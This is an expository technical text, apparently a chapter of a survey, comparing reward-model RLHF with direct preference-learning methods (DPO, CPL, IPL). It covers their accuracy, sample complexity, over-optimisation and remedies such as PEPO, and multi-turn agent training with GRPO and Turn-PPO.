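Developers can test a reward model on behaviour whose quality they already know. If it scores a spilled cup above a clean grasp, they can discover the fault before training a policy. Directly trained policies offer a substitute for this check, because their log-probabilities also imply a score for any behaviour.

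Scores computed from a policy's probabilities are less accurate than those from a separate reward model. Swamy and colleagues compared three ways of scoring summaries, all trained from the same starting network on the same comparisons. A standard reward model gave one score to the complete text, another model used the sum of a policy's log-probabilities, and DPO used log-ratios to the reference policy. The standard model predicted held-out choices best and DPO predicted them worst. The order was the same when each model picked the best of many new summaries.

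Scores from a policy are also harder to combine than reward functions. Suppose a cleaning robot has time for one room. In the left room it can either tidy, worth 10 for tidiness, or dust, worth 10 for cleanliness. In the right room, one job is worth 6 for each goal. If the two goals count equally, the right room is better, by 12 to 10. Planning with the sum of the two reward functions gives this answer.

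Adding optimal advantages sends the robot to the wrong room. For tidiness alone, the left room has an advantage of 0 and the right room −4, and the same is true for cleanliness. The sums are 0 and −8, so the robot goes left. But each advantage is calculated as if the robot will pursue only that one goal once inside the room, and the robot can't do both. Multiplying the action probabilities of two CPL policies has the same flaw, because it adds their log-probabilities, which stand for advantages in CPL.

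A reward model avoids the problem only if raters compared total rewards. If they judged by regret, the reward model has learned something close to advantages and fails in the same way. A direct method can also learn several goals together, as PreSa did with performance and safety, but developers then have to retrain the policy whenever they want a different balance.

### Joining the good parts of different recordings

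Reinforcement learning can assemble a plan that no recording shows in full. Suppose a robot in a hallway can go right to a storeroom, which is always worth 5, or left to a workshop. There, using a tool properly is worth 10 and dropping it is worth 0. In every recording where the robot starts in the hallway and goes left, it drops the tool, but in some recordings that start in the workshop, it uses the tool properly. A method that has the rewards learns from these that the workshop is worth 10, so going left is better.

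CPL can reach the same conclusion, at least with unlimited comparisons. Suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, α is 1, and each comparison uses two recordings with the same start. Raters prefer going right to going left and dropping the tool 99.3 per cent of the time, since the results differ by 5. In the workshop, they prefer proper use to dropping almost always, since the results differ by 10. To fit the workshop comparisons, the policy must give dropping a log-probability of about −10. The hallway comparisons then require

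log π(right) − log π(left) + 10 = 5,

so the policy goes left 99.3 per cent of the time. Every recorded trip to the left ended badly, but CPL puts the blame on the dropped tool.

This inference depends on knowing how often raters make rare mistakes. A small dataset may contain none, in which case every preference in the hallway would favour going right. If the policy stores a separate score for each action, each training step on those comparisons makes going right more likely. Shorter clips would help more than extra copies of the same comparison. A rater who sees only the robot entering the workshop or the storeroom can connect that step to what could follow, and prefer the workshop because of what the robot could do there.

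Reinforcement learning can also use recordings that nobody has compared, because they show where each action leads, even though they don't show whether people like the result. Hejna and Sadigh found that updating V on such recordings improved IPL. If the comparisons covered only what happens inside the two rooms, IPL could still use unlabelled recordings to learn that going left leads to the better room, but CPL would have no preference information about the hallway.

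The available test of whether CPL can combine good decisions from different episodes is indirect. CPL beat a policy that imitated the best 5 per cent of recorded episodes, and Hejna and colleagues conclude from this that it improved on the best behaviour in the data. It may have done so by combining good decisions, but it also learned from bad examples, which the imitating policy never saw, and the result doesn't separate the two explanations.

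### When should the two approaches agree?

Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, fitting a reward model and then finding its best policy, with an entropy bonus, gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly. They consider text generation, where both answers in a pair follow the same prompt. The proof assumes that the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of scores for complete answers, and that training finds the best fit in each case. The result holds for any number of comparisons. For DPO, which uses a reference policy, the proof also requires that the policy network can represent the best fit among all possible policies.

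In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) ask what happens when the networks can't represent everything they need to. They assume unlimited comparisons, perfect optimisation and a single response to each prompt, and they measure a policy by its true reward minus the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

| The networks can represent | Result |
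|---|---|
| The true reward and the best policy | Both approaches find the best policy |
| The true reward but not the best policy | Reward-model RLHF is at least as good as DPO |
| The best policy but not the true reward | DPO is at least as good as reward-model RLHF |
| Neither | Either can win |

In the second row, reinforcement learning is given the exact reward and finds the best policy the network can represent. DPO instead fits the policy to the raters' choices. When the policy can't match them all, the closest match isn't always the policy with the highest reward, and collecting new comparisons from the current policy doesn't always fix this. Shi and colleagues reproduced these patterns with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, which they weakened by freezing half its layers.

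Differences in capacity can't easily explain the summary experiments, where the policy and the reward model used almost the same network. Swamy and colleagues suggest that many tasks are easier to check than to do. In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to learn that reaching the goal without crossing a wall is good, while a policy has to learn which way to turn in every cell. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions, so the reward model can learn a simple reward from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then computes the complicated policy from it. DPO has to learn that policy directly from the comparisons.

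If this explanation is right, the benefit should disappear when doing the task is as easy as checking it. For two-word summaries, the extra round with a reward model improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most. It gave no benefit when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a particular human summary, so a model can only check an answer by knowing that summary. Other explanations fit the results less well. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the extra round barely changed the result, so the benefit didn't come simply from having more samples. The extra round also helped when all the original comparisons came from a single policy, so the benefit didn't depend on varied data.

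All these tests used summarisation, and Swamy and colleagues present the explanation as the one with the least evidence against it. They expect a larger gap in multi-turn tasks, which need more planning, but didn't test any. With enough comparisons the gap should disappear, because the data would show the right action in every situation. The original MetaWorld results are at least compatible with this, since CPL's largest lead over P-IQL came with millions of comparisons.

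### How many comparisons does each approach need?

Shi and colleagues prove that a reward model can be more accurate than DPO with the same data because its target is simpler. In their example, a model writes two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only k of d features. A reward model can exploit this sparsity. DPO has to learn a Q-value for the first token, which also depends on what the reference policy is likely to write next, and that dependence can involve all d features. With n comparisons, the squared error in the predicted reward differences is at most of order k log d / n for the reward model and at least of order d / n for DPO.

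Suppose there are 1,000 features and 50 of them matter, a share within the range that earlier work found in a real reward model. Then k log d is about 345, so the reward model's error would be around a third of DPO's if the unknown constants in the two bounds were equal. The theorem also covers only two tokens, assumes that the features enter linearly, and treats the reward for the second token as known.

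The favourable bound also requires an estimator that limits the number of features directly, which is hard to compute. A practical alternative has a bound of √(k log d / n). DPO's lower bound holds only when n is at least about d², and in that range the practical estimator's bound is no smaller than d / n. The proof therefore doesn't establish an advantage for the practical estimator.

Experiments broadly support this. Shi and colleagues trained on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons of which answer was better or safer. With fewer comparisons, a reward model outperformed DPO's implied reward on both questions. Hejna and Sadigh's robot results show a similar but weaker trend. The table gives the average success rate across their five MetaWorld tasks.

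| Comparisons | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 44.0 | 48.1 | 46.3 | 60.3 |
| IPL | 40.7 | 48.9 | 55.1 | 62.6 |

The reward model performed better only with the smallest dataset. The differences at 500 and 4,000 comparisons are smaller than the typical variation between runs, so this is weak evidence at best.

Any method that learns from one label per sequence needs a lot of data when sequences are long. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies tasks of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, where the learner receives only a noisy total. To come within ε of the best policy, the learner needs on the order of H⁴/ε² recorded trajectories, even if transitions are deterministic and the recordings cover the best policy's behaviour well. Earlier work had put the minimum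 at H³/ε² when the learner receives a reward at every step. Doubling the length of a task therefore multiplies the number of trajectories needed by 16 instead of 8.

Their algorithm matches this limit, up to logarithmic factors, by learning a reward for each step and a value function, and favoring policies whose value it can estimate with confidence. They extend its guarantee to comparisons of two trajectories, with the same dependence on H apart from constants that come from the preference model. The guarantee requires that raters compare total rewards and that the networks can represent the true rewards and values, so it doesn't cover CPL, which assumes that raters judge decisions.

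Learning is much harder when a trajectory counts as a success only if every step succeeds, and the label records only success or failure. Nearly all recorded trajectories may then fail and get the same label. Ren and Xie construct tasks of this kind where the number of trajectories any learner needs grows as 2ᴴ, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, their bound is more than 260,000 trajectories. Keeping the reward model doesn't help, because the labels don't contain the information it would need.

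### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Training too hard against a learned reward eventually makes behaviour worse, because the policy exploits the reward model's errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by letting one reward model play the role of the human raters. It labelled data for a second reward model, and they trained policies against the second while tracking the score from the first. For reinforcement learning, the true score follows the curve

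R(d) = d (a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model's size and data. The score rises, peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and then falls.

Removing the reward model doesn't remove this problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of three sizes with DPO and two related losses, at seven penalty strengths. Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference policy. With weak penalties, the best results came a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The curve for reward models fitted these results well, but a simple quadratic in d did about equally well. The smallest model (1 billion parameters) deteriorated almost at once, while the largest (6.9 billion)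 was less affected.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline in direct methods to a loss that doesn't constrain the policy enough. CPL has the same weakness, since many policies fit a limited set of comparisons equally well. Rafailov and colleagues also found that, within each model size, neither the loss nor the share of comparisons the policy ranked correctly was a good guide to its win rate, so these training figures can't be relied on to reveal a decline.

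Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, found the same rise and fall in DPO with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Stopping at the lowest loss on held-out data again missed the best version. Their remedy, PEPO, divides the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a policy on each with a slightly more cautious version of the DPO loss. It then gives each answer the lowest probability that any policy gives it, apart from a correction for each policy's scale, and rescales the results. Answers that look good only because of accidents in one subset therefore lose most of their probability. For example, if two policies give one answer probabilities of 0.30 and 0.02, and another 0.20 and 0.15, the first answer counts as 0.02 and the second as 0.15 before the correction and rescaling.

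With two or three policies, PEPO's win rates rose and then stayed level. On AlpacaEval 2, it beat its starting model 76.1 per cent of the time with Llama and 87.2 per cent with Mistral, compared with 70.7 and 82.8 per cent for the better of two earlier remedies for over-optimisation. PEPO makes answering slower because several policies have to evaluate each answer, and it doesn't produce a single network that developers could train further.

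PEPO's proof only requires the data to cover the answers of the policy it is compared with, whereas guarantees for DPO require the data to cover all policies. But PEPO's error bound contains the square of the number of possible answers. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so the bound is too large to be useful for real text, and the theorem would require more than 7,500 separate policies. The evidence that two or three are enough comes only from experiments.

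### How developers train agents that act over several turns

According to Swamy and colleagues, nearly all of the most capable language models of early 2025 went through reinforcement learning. For general preferences, developers used the two-stage method with a reward model. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also learned by reinforcement learning on their own attempts. DPO kept a narrower role. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call it the de facto standard for offline preference training, where the comparisons are fixed in advance. These are researchers' descriptions of the field, and a company may well use both approaches at different stages.

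*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning is commonly preferred to offline methods for training agents that use tools, because good step-by-step supervision is hard to obtain. This kind of training often has no reward model to drop. In the paper's two environments, the WebShop shopping site and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a program calculates the reward. PPO does learn a *critic*, but it predicts how much reward will follow from a state (V), whereas a reward model predicts what people prefer.

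GRPO, the most common algorithm for such agents at the time, works without a critic. It makes several attempts at the same task, subtracts their average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. The result is used as the advantage for every token in that attempt. This is a crude measure over several turns, because if the agent searches well and then buys carelessly, both steps get the same low advantage. Unpredictable replies from the environment also add noise. In Li and colleagues' experiments, with models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, GRPO training often collapsed abruptly, especially when the model wrote long chains of reasoning.

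PPO was more stable, but its usual form treats each token as a separate action. Within a reply, the next state is the same text plus one token. Between replies, the environment suddenly adds a whole block of text. Li and colleagues argue that this mixture makes the values hard for the critic to learn. Turn-PPO therefore treats each complete reply as one action. The state is the full history up to and including the latest message from the environment, and the critic estimates its value once, at the end of that message. In the simplest case, the advantage of reply n is

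γV(sₙ₊₁) − V(sₙ),

or the final reward minus V(sₙ) for the last reply. All tokens in a reply share its advantage, and PPO's limit on how far the policy can change also applies to the reply as a whole. The computational cost is the same as for token-level PPO.

This also avoids the bias that luck causes in M-DPO. In the earlier router example, restarting is worth 3, while asking the user to run a test leads to 10 four times in ten and to 0 otherwise. If the policy chooses each half the time, the starting state is worth 3.5. Without discounting, the estimated advantage of asking is 6.5 after a lucky reply and −3.5 after an unlucky one, which averages 0.5. Restarting has an advantage of −0.5. Because policy-gradient methods weight each update by the advantage, the effects of luck average out over many attempts, and training moves towards asking. Preference labels record only which choice turned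 out better, and that is usually restarting.

Li and colleagues report that Turn-PPO outperformed token-level PPO, both with and without long reasoning. Turn-PPO requires a second large network for the critic and an environment in which the model can make thousands of attempts, which is practical with a shopping simulator but not with a physical robot or a human user.
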